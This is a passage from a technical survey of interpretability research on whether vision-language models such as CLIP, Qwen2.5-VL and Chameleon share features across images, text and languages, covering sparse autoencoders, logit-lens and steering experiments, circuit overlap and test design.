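The proposed explanation is that an SAE keeps only the features with the highest scores on each input and sets the rest to zero. In an invented example, a photograph of a dog scores 0.55 along the dog direction and its caption scores 0.45, because the two sets of embeddings lie in slightly different places. Without a cut-off, the modality score would be 0.55/(0.55 + 0.45) = 0.55. With a cut-off at 0.5, the feature is active only on the photograph, and the modality score becomes 1. An SAE can therefore make a direction that both modalities use look specific to one of them.

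Papadimitriou and colleagues also looked for pairs of features that link images and text. They gave each pair a bridge score, which is the cosine similarity of the two features' directions multiplied by how strongly the features are active together on matching images and captions. For example, an image feature for surfboards was linked to a cluster of text features for related descriptions. On this account, the models match pictures with captions largely through separate features that point in similar directions.

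### Separate dictionaries for images and text

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, found that the image and text directions for a concept are not nearly identical, which they should be if the cut-off explained the whole split. For CLIP, SigLIP 2 and two other models built like CLIP, they trained one SAE on image embeddings and another on text embeddings, so the two modalities didn't compete for places in one dictionary.

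To match the features, they ran both SAEs on captioned photographs and measured how closely each image feature's activity followed each text feature's activity. A feature for dogs in photographs should be active on roughly the same photo-caption pairs as a feature for dogs in captions. They then computed the cosine distance between the directions of matched features, which is 1 minus their cosine similarity, so identical directions have a distance of 0.

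Features that were active together more consistently had closer directions. But even when the correlation was at least 0.8, the distances between directions did not cluster near zero, and larger versions of the four models showed the same pattern. Two CLIP features for baseball had a correlation of 0.67 and a distance of 0.42.

Co-activation can produce wrong matches, because an image feature for baseball bats and a text feature for catchers would be active on many of the same pairs. Lee and colleagues therefore added a test based on human labels. They took 65 object categories from COCO, each with at least 50 photographs and 50 captions. For each category, they separately picked the image feature that best distinguished photographs containing the object from other photographs and the text feature that best distinguished captions mentioning it from other captions. The mean distance between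 the two directions was 0.511, which corresponds to an angle of about 61 degrees.

Even two SAEs trained on the same data learn slightly different directions, so a distance between features from different modalities should be compared with a baseline from within one modality. Lee and colleagues provide such a baseline for features matched by co-activation, using pairs with a correlation of at least 0.6.

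| Features compared | Mean cosine distance |
|---|---|
| Two image SAEs | 0.168 |
| Two text SAEs | 0.170 |
| Image SAE and text SAE, all pairs | 0.560 |
| Image SAE and text SAE, both features among the 10% most stable | 0.34 |
| Image SAE and text SAE, both features among the 5% most stable | 0.27 |

The figure to compare with the baseline is 0.560. The 0.511 figure comes from features chosen differently and has no baseline of its own.

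Random variation in training therefore explains only a small part of the distance for typical features. But it matters more than the first three rows indicate, because the distance halves for the features that SAEs learn most reliably. Lee and colleagues suggest that concepts also differ because contrastive training may align common concepts better than rare ones, which contribute to fewer training pairs.

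The baseline also has an advantage because its two image SAEs receive exactly the same vectors, whereas a photograph and its caption differ in content. An image feature for dogs might include some of the grass and leads that often appear with dogs, which captions seldom mention. These differences could account for part of the distance.

The two directions are related. Their cosine similarity averaged 0.489 across the 65 categories. Two random directions in a space of 512 dimensions, the size of the smaller CLIP embeddings, usually have a cosine similarity within 0.1 of zero.

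### What merging two directions costs

Whether an SAE learns one feature or two for a concept depends on how much accuracy it would lose by using one feature for both modalities. Let a be the image direction for "dog" and b the text direction, each of length 1, with a cosine similarity of ρ = 0.489. If both are equally strong, the best single direction lies halfway between them:

w = (a + b) ÷ ‖a + b‖

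The part of a that lies along w has length √((1 + ρ)/2) = √0.7445 ≈ 0.86. The share of its squared length that this single feature misses is

1 − (1 + ρ)/2 = (1 − ρ)/2 = 0.511/2 ≈ 0.26

The loss for b is the same, so merging loses about 26 per cent of the squared length, while two separate features lose nothing. At the distance of 0.27 that Lee and colleagues found for the most stable features, merging would lose about 13 per cent.

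Lee and colleagues prove, for a simplified SAE, that training keeps the two directions apart when the dictionary has room for both. When it doesn't, the SAE has to merge some directions, and it tends to merge those that are closest. These could be the image and text directions for "dog" or the directions for "husky" and "wolf". The amount of sharing measured with an SAE can therefore depend on the size of its dictionary.

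Separate features are not the only exact solution, however. Suppose each direction consists of a common part c and a part specific to its modality:

a = c + s₁ and b = c + s₂

If these parts are mutually orthogonal, c accounts for 49 per cent of the squared length of each direction. Two dictionaries can then reproduce the activations perfectly.

| Dictionary | Features active for one dog | Features needed for 1,000 concepts | Result for "dog" |
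|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1 | 2,000 | Split |
| c, s₁ and s₂, with s₁ and s₂ different for every concept | 2 | 3,000 | Shared |
| c, s₁ and s₂, with the same s₁ and s₂ for every concept | 2 | 1,002 | Shared |

Limiting an SAE to very few active features at a time favors the first dictionary, even if the model combines a common dog direction with an offset added to every image. Comparing a − b across many concepts would help distinguish these cases. If the difference is always the same, the modalities share the concept and differ by an offset. Papadimitriou and colleagues' classifier test suggests that a common offset can't explain everything, since many of their one-modality directions barely separated images from text.

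### SAEs that find more shared features

Changing how an SAE selects features can produce more features that respond to both text and images, even without information about which caption belongs to which photograph. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) uses matching pursuit, which selects one feature at a time. It finds the feature whose direction best fits the vector, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder. An ordinary SAE compares all its features with the complete vector at once.

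With CLIP embeddings of COCO photographs and captions, an ordinary SAE produced the familiar split between image features and text features. The matching-pursuit SAE's modality scores were spread much more evenly, with many features in the middle of the range. Results for SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2 were similar. Costa and colleagues suggest that the early steps remove what is specific to images or text, so later steps can find what the two have in common. In the table above, this would mean removing s₁ from the photograph and s₂ from the caption, leaving c in both. The evidence is incomplete because a modality score in the middle of the range doesn't prove that a feature responds to the same content in both modalities.

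Poor image features can also hide sharing between images and text. In Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that accepts images, an ordinary SAE learned a feature for a park bench that was also active on the surrounding grass. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, grouped neighbouring image patches that attended to one another, then trained an SAE to use the same features throughout a group and different features for different groups. Although they imposed this structure only on images, the proportion of features with consistent explanations for images and text rose by 4.3 per cent at layer 5. Other language models wrote and compared those explanations, so this modest gain depends on how accurately they did so. The study has the advantage of examining image and text positions inside one network, whereas most others use the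 final outputs of separate encoders.

Other methods use true pairs to encourage sharing. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, add a group-sparse penalty to the training loss. If feature i has strength zᵢ on a photograph and wᵢ on its caption, the penalty is

√(z₁² + w₁²) + √(z₂² + w₂²) + …

If the photograph activates feature 1 and the caption activates feature 2, both with strength 1, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. If both activate feature 1 with that strength, the penalty is only √2 ≈ 1.41. During training, Kaushik and colleagues also mask the same random set of features for both members of a pair, so both must be represented with the same remaining features.

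On 10,000 new pairs, many more features were active for both text and images than with an ordinary SAE. To test whether this sharing was useful, the researchers sorted photographs into ten classes by comparing the features active for each photograph with those active for each class name. Accuracy rose from 66 to 84 per cent, while the original CLIP embeddings reached 92 per cent.

The modality split evidently isn't limited to images, since there was a similar improvement with a model for music and text. Accuracy at sorting recordings by genre rose from 38 to 67 per cent, close to the 71 per cent for the original embeddings.

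Kaushik and colleagues also prove that if a completely split dictionary fits a set of well-aligned pairs, another dictionary fits them with some overlap in every pair. The second dictionary needs one more active feature per input, much as the shared dictionary for "dog" does. But the proof adds one dictionary entry for every pair, and it doesn't show that these extra entries stand for recognisable concepts.

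In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings* (2026), Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues combine matching pursuit with a small reward for using similar features on a photograph and its caption. They assume that a truly shared concept has the same average squared strength in both modalities. In six models of the CLIP and SigLIP families, most of the features they found, including ones for colours, objects and actions, were active for both. The features active for only one modality included ones for badly cropped pictures and for patterns in names, and a few very strong ones behaved almost like constants added to every image or every text. This resembles the dictionary with 1,002 features.

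Dhimoïla and colleagues then removed the one-modality features and tested whether the remaining ones could still match pictures with captions.

| Model | Loss in retrieval, no reward | Loss in retrieval, with reward |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, smaller version | 0.224 | 0.125 |
| CLIP, larger version | 0.039 | 0.021 |
| OpenCLIP, smaller version | 0.037 | 0.018 |
| OpenCLIP, larger version | 0.001 | 0.000 |
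| SigLIP | 0.023 | 0.006 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.007 | −0.006 |

The left-hand column shows that matching pursuit alone had already put most of the information needed for retrieval into shared features in five of the six models. The reward therefore can't have created all of the sharing. The exception, the smaller CLIP, lost a noticeable amount even with the reward. The results for the other five models conflict with Papadimitriou and colleagues' account, in which pairs of single-modality features link text and images. The two studies used different SAEs and data, so each account may be accurate for the dictionary it describes.

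### Discovering or imposing shared features

Training that rewards shared features can produce them even if the original model has none. The connector that Shen and colleagues built between DINOv2 and Vicuna is an extreme case. It encodes images and captions with one set of sparse features, and its loss penalizes differences in each feature's activity between the two. This is reasonable for a captioning system, but the resulting features can't be evidence that the two models shared them beforehand.

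Merging features worsens reconstruction only a little if their directions are nearly the same, but a lot if they are not, so reconstruction error is one check on a merge. Lee and colleagues compared several methods on CLIP. They counted a category as matched if its best image feature and best text feature were the same feature or, when the SAEs were separate, a matched pair.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Right caption ranked first | Categories matched, out of 65 |
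|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary SAE | 0.090 | 6.1% | 16 |
| With a reward for similar features | 0.091 | 4.7% | 18 |
| With the group-sparse penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 5 |
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0% | 29 |

The group-sparse penalty raised the error by 17 per cent and matched the fewest categories, which suggests that it merged different directions. However, it also gave the best ImageNet accuracy, 27 per cent compared with 25 per cent for the separate SAEs, so it must have preserved some useful correspondence. The reward had little effect, but this was not a fair test of Dhimoïla and colleagues' method, because Lee and colleagues added the reward to an ordinary SAE, without matching pursuit. In Dhimoïla and colleagues' experiments, the reward lowered the variance explained from 85.9 to 83.7 per cent for the smaller CLIP and made almost no difference for SigLIP 2.

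Even with separate SAEs, 36 of the 65 categories had no match. One reason may be that the same content is divided into different features in images and text. When Lee and colleagues replaced the one-to-one matching with a rotation, which lets an image feature correspond to a mixture of text features, the right caption ranked first for 25.5 per cent of photographs, compared with 18.7 per cent for one-to-one matching in the same run. The surfboard feature, with its cluster of text features, also fits this explanation. If so, counting only one-to-one matches would underestimate what the modalities share.

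Low reconstruction error alone doesn't show that text and images share features, because a dictionary with a single "dog" feature for both and one with a separate "dog" feature for each can both reconstruct the activations exactly. Another check is to retrain the sparse autoencoder (SAE) with the captions shuffled so that they no longer match their images. Any sharing that remains can't come from matching content.

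Dhimoïla and colleagues ran a related test on artificial vectors built from known features. When the image and text versions of each shared feature were identical, the SAE without the reward scored 0.29 out of 1 at recovering the pattern of feature use, and the SAE with the reward scored 0.52. When the two versions differed, both scored about 0.82, so the reward did no visible harm.

This is reassuring for a small reward, but a large one would force features to merge. Lee and colleagues calculate that, for a simplified SAE with a single concept, merging becomes the better solution when the reward's weight exceeds 2(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), which is about 0.69 for ρ = 0.489. Dhimoïla and colleagues used a weight of about 0.0001, although the two weights are not on the same scale. They chose the largest value that kept the explained variance within 0.05 of the original, and they acknowledge that the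 result is sensitive to this choice.

A stricter test would withhold a concept, as in the control for connectors. Researchers could leave dogs out of the pairs used for the reward or penalty, but still train the SAE to reconstruct photographs of dogs and captions about dogs separately. If both then activated the same feature, the match could not have come from pairs involving dogs. This test requires both paired and unpaired data, which Kaushik and colleagues point out their method could combine. Their published tests use new pictures, but the classes include common animals and vehicles that the training captions probably mention often.

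### Running the same analysis on languages

Harrasse and colleagues did the equivalent of part of this analysis for languages, and their evenness scores were high in the middle layers. Modality scores from ordinary SAEs suggest much less sharing between images and text, but the comparison is unfair because Harrasse and colleagues examined the inside of a single network, where sharing fell again in the last layers, while the CLIP studies examined the final outputs of two encoders.

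Measuring how evenly features activate also can't replace comparing their directions. Schut and colleagues compared steering directions across languages, but they derived those directions from chosen examples, so their results don't provide a cross-language equivalent of the 0.560 that Lee and colleagues measured between image and text features.

SigLIP 2 could supply a rough equivalent, because it accepts text in many languages. A researcher could train one SAE on English captions and another on their French translations, then match the features as Lee and colleagues did. But SigLIP 2 processes both languages with one text encoder and photographs with another encoder, which favors matches between the languages over matches between text and photographs. A model such as Qwen2.5-VL would allow a fairer test, since the same layers process photographs, English and French.

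The three sets of activations should come from the same layer and have equal numbers of examples, and the SAEs should have the same size and number of active features. Averaging over positions would prevent the hundreds of patches in a photograph from outweighing the ten or so tokens in a caption. The researcher would also need to subtract each set's average and train two SAEs on each set to measure how much SAEs trained on the same set differ.

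The French text should include both translations of the English captions and captions that French speakers wrote independently from the photographs. An English caption and an independent French caption leave out different details, as a photograph and its caption do. If the directions for English and independent French captions were almost as far apart as those for images and text, incomplete descriptions would explain much of the distance that Lee and colleagues found. If both French versions stayed close to English while the photographs remained far away, the model would be using more distinct directions for images than for another language.

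## Test whether shared features do the same work inside one model

An SAE may find one "dog" feature that is active for both photographs and captions, but the model may not use it in the same way for both. Researchers can test this by changing the activations and comparing the effects on the model's answers. Anthropic did this for languages in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features from English prompts changed answers in Chinese. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu et al., 2024) reports similar tests on languages, images and audio, so its results come closest to a direct comparison.

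### The semantic hub hypothesis

The name comes from a neuroscience theory that one region of the brain, the hub, combines information from sight, hearing and the other senses. Wu and colleagues propose that a language model likewise converts every kind of input into a common form in its middle layers, and that this form is closest to the type of data that dominated the model's training, usually English text.

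Their similarity test compares matching inputs, such as a sentence and its translation, with mismatched ones. At each layer they compute

margin = average similarity of matching pairs − average similarity of mismatched pairs

If matching pairs have a cosine similarity of 0.62 and mismatched pairs 0.55 (invented figures), the margin is 0.07. The mismatched pairs are the baseline, as unrelated paragraphs are when researchers count features shared across languages.

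They also use the logit lens, which reads next-word scores from an earlier layer. For an activation h, the probability of word i is

pᵢ = exp(oᵢ·h) ÷ Σⱼ exp(oⱼ·h)

where oᵢ is the word's output vector, which the model normally uses to score that word at the last layer, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose a model has processed the Chinese for "This paper is so hard to". If the product oᵢ·h is 3 for "write" and 1 for the Chinese equivalent (again invented), the English word is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely at that layer, even if the model goes on to produce the Chinese one.

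Finally, they intervene by adding vectors taken from English words while the model processes something else, then check whether the output changes as expected from those words.

### Results for languages, sums and code

Across 5,260 English sentences and their Chinese translations, the models' internal representations were more similar for matching pairs than for mismatched ones, most clearly in the middle layers. This was true of Llama 2 and Llama 3, which were trained mostly on English, of the mainly Chinese Baichuan 2, and of BLOOM, whose training data was fairly balanced.

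The logit lens gave more varied results. While Llama 3 processed Chinese, the English equivalent of the next word was more likely than the Chinese word from about layer 17 to layer 31. In Baichuan 2, the middle layers were closer to Chinese even when the input was English. In BLOOM, the closest vocabulary entries were mostly symbols with no clear meaning. But BLOOM passed the similarity test, so a model can evidently have common representations that the logit lens doesn't reveal.

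Wu and colleagues also found similar patterns in arithmetic and code. The representation of "5+3" was closer to that of "two plus six" than to those of sums with a different value, which suggests that "5+3" and "five plus three" don't match only because "5" resembles "five". When Llama 2 processed a list in Python code, its middle layers often favoured the English word "and" after a comma, even though the code continued with something else.

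The interventions covered all of these inputs as well as images and sounds.

| Input | Change made with English words | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish and Chinese text | Shift the sentiment using "Good" and "Bad" | About as effective as words in the text's own language |
| Sums such as "4=1+3" | Lower the number after the plus sign by one | Up to more than 90% became correct longer sums, such as "4=1+2+1" |
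| Python code | Add "start" and subtract "end" in a call to the range function | Up to 67% of calls gained a starting value |
| Two-coloured images | Replace one colour with the word for another | In up to more than 80% of cases, the model named the new colour and the untouched one |
| Animal sounds | Replace one animal's name with another's | Answers about whether the animal was a mammal moved in the intended direction |

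For sentiment, English words sometimes worked better than words in the text's own language. In Llama 2, using "Bueno" and "Malo" did not make Spanish text more negative, while using "Good" and "Bad" lowered its sentiment score from 0.144 to 0.097. For sums, the extra "+1" is weaker evidence that the edit affected the model's reasoning than Wu and colleagues suggest, because once the model has written "4=1+2", another 1 is needed to make the equation correct.

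### Results for images

For images, Wu and colleagues compared 1,000 photographs with their captions in LLaVA, an adapter model, and Chameleon, a jointly trained one. Matching pairs were again more similar than mismatched ones, although neither model is directly trained to make their vectors similar, as CLIP is. Serra and colleagues found image and text vectors far apart in Chameleon, but both results can hold because a separation that is the same for every pair doesn't affect the margin between matching and mismatched pairs.

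With plain red, green, blue and black images, the word closest to a patch in LLaVA was the correct colour just over 20 per cent of the time at the best layer. With photographs, the logit lens gave nouns from the right caption a higher probability than nouns from an unrelated one in both LLaVA and Chameleon. Wu and colleagues then compared individual patches with labels for the objects they showed. In LLaVA, the right labels scored clearly higher than the wrong ones. In Chameleon, they scored higher at only one middle layer, and the difference was not statistically significant.

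Chameleon still responded to the colour intervention. Wu and colleagues gave it images with two colours and, from a chosen layer onwards, replaced the activations for one colour's patches with the output vector for a new colour minus the output vector for the old one. They then asked Chameleon what the two colours were. Inserting "green" might make the word "green" more likely in any answer, so they counted a success only if Chameleon also named the untouched colour correctly.

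The experiment used only 48 combinations of four colours, and even without an edit, Chameleon couldn't answer harder questions, such as which country's flag has these colours. The experiment shows that an English word vector can stand in for a patch, but not that red patches normally represent red along the same direction, because the inserted vector may work much as a typed word would. Wu and colleagues point out that the vector differs from typed text in some ways, such as staying the same at every layer, but these differences don't rule out that explanation. A stronger test would remove the direction for "red" from a real red image and check whether the model could still name the colour.

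### Results for sounds

The audio tests used SALMONN, an adapter model for sound and text, and ten-second recordings with labels such as "duck quacking". In the middle layers, 1,000 recordings were more similar to their own labels than to other labels. The logit lens also gave the words in the right label a higher probability than those in an unrelated label.

Wu and colleagues played the model 1,000 animal sounds and asked, "Is this animal a mammal?" At layer 13, they added the output vector for another animal's name and subtracted the one for the real animal. The stronger the edit, the more the answer moved towards the inserted animal's category, from "yes" to "no" or the reverse. The model couldn't answer correctly by repeating the inserted name, so this is better evidence than the colour test that later layers use the inserted meaning.

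### Tests that images and sounds don't allow

With Chinese text, the logit lens can compare an English word with the Chinese word that actually comes next. LLaVA and SALMONN have no vocabulary entries for pictures or sounds to compare with the English word, so the results can't show that English dominates over a picture's own format, as it does over Chinese in Llama 3. Wu and colleagues also couldn't check short stretches of a recording against labels, as they did with image patches, because positions in SALMONN's sequence don't correspond to definite parts of the sound.

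All their interventions ran from English to another input. Zeng and colleagues later tested transfer in both directions between text and images, and the results varied by concept. Krojer and colleagues found that the logit lens underestimates how readable image patches are.

### Counting in a list and in a picture

A model might use the same direction for pictures and text but process the two with different components. Nikankin and colleagues compared those components in Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma 3 12B, which all accept images. In the text version of their counting task, a model received a list such as "book tree book cup cup ball tree" and had to count the trees. In the image version, it counted objects in a generated picture.

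They first looked for each version's circuit, a small set of attention heads and MLP neurons that can do the task almost on their own. They paired every prompt with one that had a different answer, then estimated how much patching in each component's activation from the second prompt would change the right answer's lead over the other. Patching each component separately would have taken too long, so they approximated the effects from the model's gradients.

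They then kept the highest-ranked components and replaced the activations of all the others with those from the other prompt. A circuit's faithfulness is

(lead with the circuit intact − lead with nothing intact) ÷ (normal lead − lead with nothing intact)

As an invented example, if these leads are 5 normally, 3.9 with only the circuit intact and −1 with nothing intact, faithfulness is (3.9 + 1)/(5 + 1) ≈ 0.82. Nikankin and colleagues chose the smallest circuit that scored above 0.80. For counting in Qwen2-VL, the text circuit contained 5 per cent of the model's components and the image circuit contained 8 per cent.

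They split each circuit into three parts by position, covering the list or picture, the question, and the last position in the prompt, where the model produces its answer. For each part, they divided the number of components shared by both circuits by the number in either, then corrected for the overlap between random circuits of the same size. They also swapped parts between the two circuits. The table gives the results across counting and four other tasks.

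| Part of the circuit | Components in common | Effect of exchanging it |
|---|---|---|
| List or picture | Almost none | Faithfulness fell to the level of random components |
| Question | 12% | Little change |
| Answer | 38% | Little change |

Because the parts for the question and the answer were interchangeable, the average overlap of 18 per cent may exaggerate the difference between the formats. If several heads can do the same job, one may rank higher for text and another for images.

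The failed exchange is also hard to interpret. A picture and a list have no matching positions, so Nikankin and colleagues had to apply the exchanged components at every position in the list or picture, which could have caused some of the damage. Still, the division resembles what Zhang and colleagues found for the past tense in English and Chinese, where the model used the same components for what the languages share and separate ones for what differs. For counting, the separate part is larger because it includes all the processing of the picture.

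### Feeding later activations back into earlier layers

Nikankin and colleagues then compared each image vector with the most similar vector from the matching text. The similarity rose in deeper layers, but by the layers where it was high, later positions in the prompt had already taken in much of the information from the picture. They therefore tried a repair called back-patching. For counting in Qwen2-VL, they saved the picture's activations from around layer 20, ran the prompt again and inserted those activations around layer 15.

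Qwen2-VL's accuracy at counting in pictures rose by about 4 percentage points from 70.9 per cent. Its accuracy for lists was 79.3 per cent. Across all models and tasks, the average gain was 4.6 points, about a third of the accuracy gap between images and text. The researchers reported results from the best pair of layers for each task, so the gains are probably somewhat larger than they would be with layers chosen in advance.

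Back-patching also gives the model extra computation, so they applied it to the text prompts as a control. Accuracy rose less for text than for images in about 79 per cent of comparisons. This supports their explanation that image vectors become useful too late, although facts about people and landmarks were an exception in two models. Repeating the procedure usually lowered accuracy. On 3,000 ordinary questions about photographs, a single round raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points.

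Pictures were the easier format for Pixtral, which counted correctly in 66 per cent of them but only 49 per cent of text lists. Back-patching still raised its score on pictures slightly. The method may therefore work partly by making information available earlier, whether or not the later activations' resemblance to text also helps.

### Following features from a picture to an answer

Circuits made of heads and neurons show where a model computes something, but not which concepts it uses. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) traced features through Gemma 3 4B with a method similar to the one Anthropic used on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that combined a thing's appearance with its meaning emerged only around layer 20 of 34. Features in earlier layers were mostly specific to images or text.

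Wybitul and colleagues had matched pictures with words from layer 1 of the same model. Both findings can be true, because an early layer may have similar directions for a word and a picture without a single feature that responds to both. Yang and colleagues also studied the output of the MLPs, and features there may form later than similarities in the residual stream.

In one example, Gemma received a picture of Mars and the words "This is the planet". Yang and colleagues suppressed the features for the appearance of Mars and activated ones they had found with a picture of Earth. Later features and the final answer changed to Earth. This shows that features from pictures can determine the answer, but testing whether pictures and text share features would require inserting features found with the word "Earth" instead.

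The model may also do part of some tasks in visual form. When it received a picture of "1+2", features for the appearance of the numeral 3 became active in the middle layers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily tell whether such features help compute the answer or only represent it. Their evidence is mostly examples from one model, with hand-assembled circuits.

### Task directions and text-derived steering

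A model has to represent what to do with a picture as well as what the picture shows. Suppose a prompt lists several countries with their capitals, and an activation at the end of the prompt represents the task "name the capital". A researcher could patch this activation into a run that contains only a picture of a flag and see whether the model names a capital. *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* (Luo, Darrell and Bar, 2024) reports that such task vectors work across text and images, and that patching in the vector worked better than putting the full task information in the prompt. The vector could even come from the original language model, before it had learned to process images.

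These results suggest that image training reuses existing representations of tasks. They are weaker evidence about features that represent what a picture shows, because the instruction "name the capital" is the same for a written country and a flag, even if the model represents the country and the flag differently.

In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) also took directions from the original language models. To find one for spatial relations, they averaged the activations on relevant words in a set of sentences and subtracted the average for the other words. They then added it to models that accept images, choosing the layer and strength using questions separate from the test questions. The table shows the percentage of questions about spatial relations that each model answered correctly.

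| Model | No steering | Text positions only | Image positions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 3B | 76.0 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 |
| PaliGemma 2 10B | 79.3 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 83.3 |
| Idefics3 8B | 73.3 | 80.0 | 76.7 | 80.7 |

Most of the gain came from steering the text of the question. Steering only the picture, which is the closer test of shared features, helped two models less and made the third slightly worse. The test had only 150 questions, so a gain of 7.3 points is 11 more correct answers. A carefully chosen prompt helped only one of the three models on this task.

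On five other datasets, the same method raised accuracy by an average of 7.6 points, compared with 1.0 for prompting. The largest gain was in counting simple shapes, where Idefics3's accuracy rose from 60 to 94 per cent. But Gan and colleagues' main results don't include a comparison with random directions of the same size, which would show how much of the improvement depends on the direction's meaning.

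*Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, 2026) gives a reason to be cautious about steering image positions. Zhou doubled the strength of SAE features associated with particular kinds of visual question in Qwen3-VL-8B. This changed 11 per cent of the answers on the test set but raised accuracy by only 0.4 points. Adding another set of relevant features lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, even though Zhou kept the overall size of the change the same. Changing features can therefore affect answers without reliably controlling them, so a test should check predictions of how answers will change, rather than only count the changes.

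### Wording can change how the model represents a picture

Song, Lepori and Pavlick showed in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (August 2026) that the words before a picture can change the picture's activations, which comparisons between pictures and text usually treat as fixed. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B a question, such as which shape is left of the green circle, followed by a picture of three coloured shapes.

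In the middle and late layers of Qwen2.5-VL, a simple classifier could predict from a shape's vectors whether the question was about that shape. It did no better than chance when the earlier text merely described the shapes. Song and colleagues then computed a direction for "this is the relevant object". When they added it to the wrong shape's vectors and removed it from the right shape's, the model nearly always named the wrong shape. In counting tasks, the edits changed the answer as intended about 60 per cent of the time. Edits with random vectors were less effective. The direction also worked on photographs.

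The prompt's wording also affected features of the shapes. Asking Qwen2.5-VL to focus on shape or colour strengthened the directions for that property. When Song and colleagues stopped the relevant object's vectors from changing in the late layers, the model became less confident in the right answer.

This complicates the evidence from Wu and colleagues' logit-lens test with plain colours. The question about the colour came before the image, which may have made colour words easier to read from the patches. Repeating the test with the question after the image would show how much the question contributed. Comparisons between photographs and captions need the same precaution, because placing a question before only one of them could create or hide a difference.

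### How to test a text-derived direction on images

Suppose a researcher has used sentences about dogs to find a direction for "asleep", and wants to use it to detect sleeping animals in pictures. A fair test has several parts:

- **Matched content.** Each pair of pictures should show the same animal and room, once asleep and once awake, and each pair of captions should describe the same two scenes. Otherwise, the detector might respond to sofas or dim light.
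- **Held-out concepts.** If the training sentences mention only dogs, the test can use cats. Success with cats is better evidence of a general feature for sleep.
- **A baseline within text.** The detector should first face new captions about cats. Probes can fail on unfamiliar text too, as Kramár and colleagues found with long prompts, so a low score on pictures alone doesn't show that the change of modality caused the failure.
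- **A detector trained on pictures.** This shows how much information about sleep the model's image activations contain.

The researcher can then compute

transfer = (accuracy in the new form − chance) ÷ (accuracy on new captions − chance)

With invented results and a chance level of 50 per cent, the comparison might look like this.

| Detector | Test material about cats | Accuracy | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
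| From English sentences | New English captions | 95% | 1.00 |
| From English sentences | French translations | 93% | 0.96 |
| From English sentences | Pictures | 80% | 0.67 |
| From pictures of dogs | Pictures | 90% | – |

Here the direction transfers better to French than to pictures. The picture-trained detector scored 90 per cent, so the image activations contain information about sleep that the text-derived direction misses. If that detector had also scored 80 per cent, the pictures might simply have been harder to judge.

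A constant offset between images and text can make a good direction look useless. Suppose captions score an average of +1 for sleeping cats and −1 for cats that are awake, and the detector's threshold is 0. If pictures of the same two groups score 4.5 and 3.5, the detector will classify every cat as asleep, even though the direction still scores sleeping cats higher. Subtracting the average score for neutral pictures, say 4.0, gives +0.5 and −0.5, and the detector then classifies both groups correctly. The researcher should report results before and after this correction, and calculate the average from pictures outside the test set.

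Steering experiments need similar controls. A random direction of the same size shows how much any disturbance changes the answer, and a direction found with pictures shows how large an effect is possible. A picture of two cats is an especially useful test, because adding "asleep" only to the patches of the cat on the left should change the description of that cat but not the other. Questions about colour or number can show whether the edit affected anything else.

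### Safety-relevant directions

Directions related to safety do transfer from text to images to some extent. D'Incà and colleagues measured how well one distinguishes safe from unsafe pictures by computing

separation = average similarity of unsafe pictures to the direction − average similarity of safe pictures to it

The separation was small in all three models they examined in detail, but it grew after they subtracted the average activation for neutral images. Their full method makes this correction, chooses the layer without labelled images, and strengthens refusal only when an input already moves the model towards refusing. Across five models, it improved safety on images and video while largely preserving performance on ordinary tasks.

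*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that directions derived from text increased refusal of risky combinations of images and text. They generally also increased refusal of harmless inputs, but directions from some layers were more selective.

A trained safety classifier can also generalise to a kind of input missing from its training. In *OmniGuard* (2025), a classifier for text, images, video and audio scored 64.6 per cent on audio when its training included audio and 65.1 per cent when it didn't, on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. But the audio test included synthetic readings of written examples, which is close to testing the same text in another format.

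These results don't show whether safety directions transfer as well to images as to other languages, because D'Incà and colleagues tested images and video but not a second language. A direct comparison would take one direction from English text and measure its transfer score on Chinese translations and on pictures with matching content, in the same model and at the same layer. It would also need to report errors on harmless inputs separately, since a direction that increases refusal of everything could appear to transfer well.

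## Test for content that one modality cannot express

A direction for "asleep" can transfer from captions to pictures because both can convey that an animal is asleep. But some content can be expressed in only one of the two. An ordinary caption can't specify the exact grey of a dog's coat, and a photograph can't express the rule that the dog must stay off the sofa. A French translation of English text can express the rule and describe the coat as precisely as the original. This difference is the most direct argument that images and text can't share everything in the way two languages nearly can. The argument concerns full coverage, the strongest of the four meanings of "shared".

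| Content | Photograph or recording | Ordinary sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Exact shade of the coat | Gives colour values for every patch | "Grey" fits many shades |
| Pose | Shows the angle of each leg | "Curled up" fits many poses |
| Texture of the sofa | Shows each thread and crease | "Rough" fits many fabrics |
| Timbre of a cello | Contains the sound itself | "Warm" also fits a clarinet |
| There is no cat | Also contains no piano and no bus | Names the missing thing |
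| The dog may wake soon | Looks the same if it won't | "May" |
| The dog must stay off the sofa | Looks the same without the rule | "Must" |
| Loyalty | A dog waiting at a door could be hungry | One word |

A longer description helps in the first four rows by narrowing the range, but more pixels don't help in the last four. A sign with a crossed-out dog conveys a rule only to people who have learned the convention, so it works much like a word.

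### Languages also have gaps

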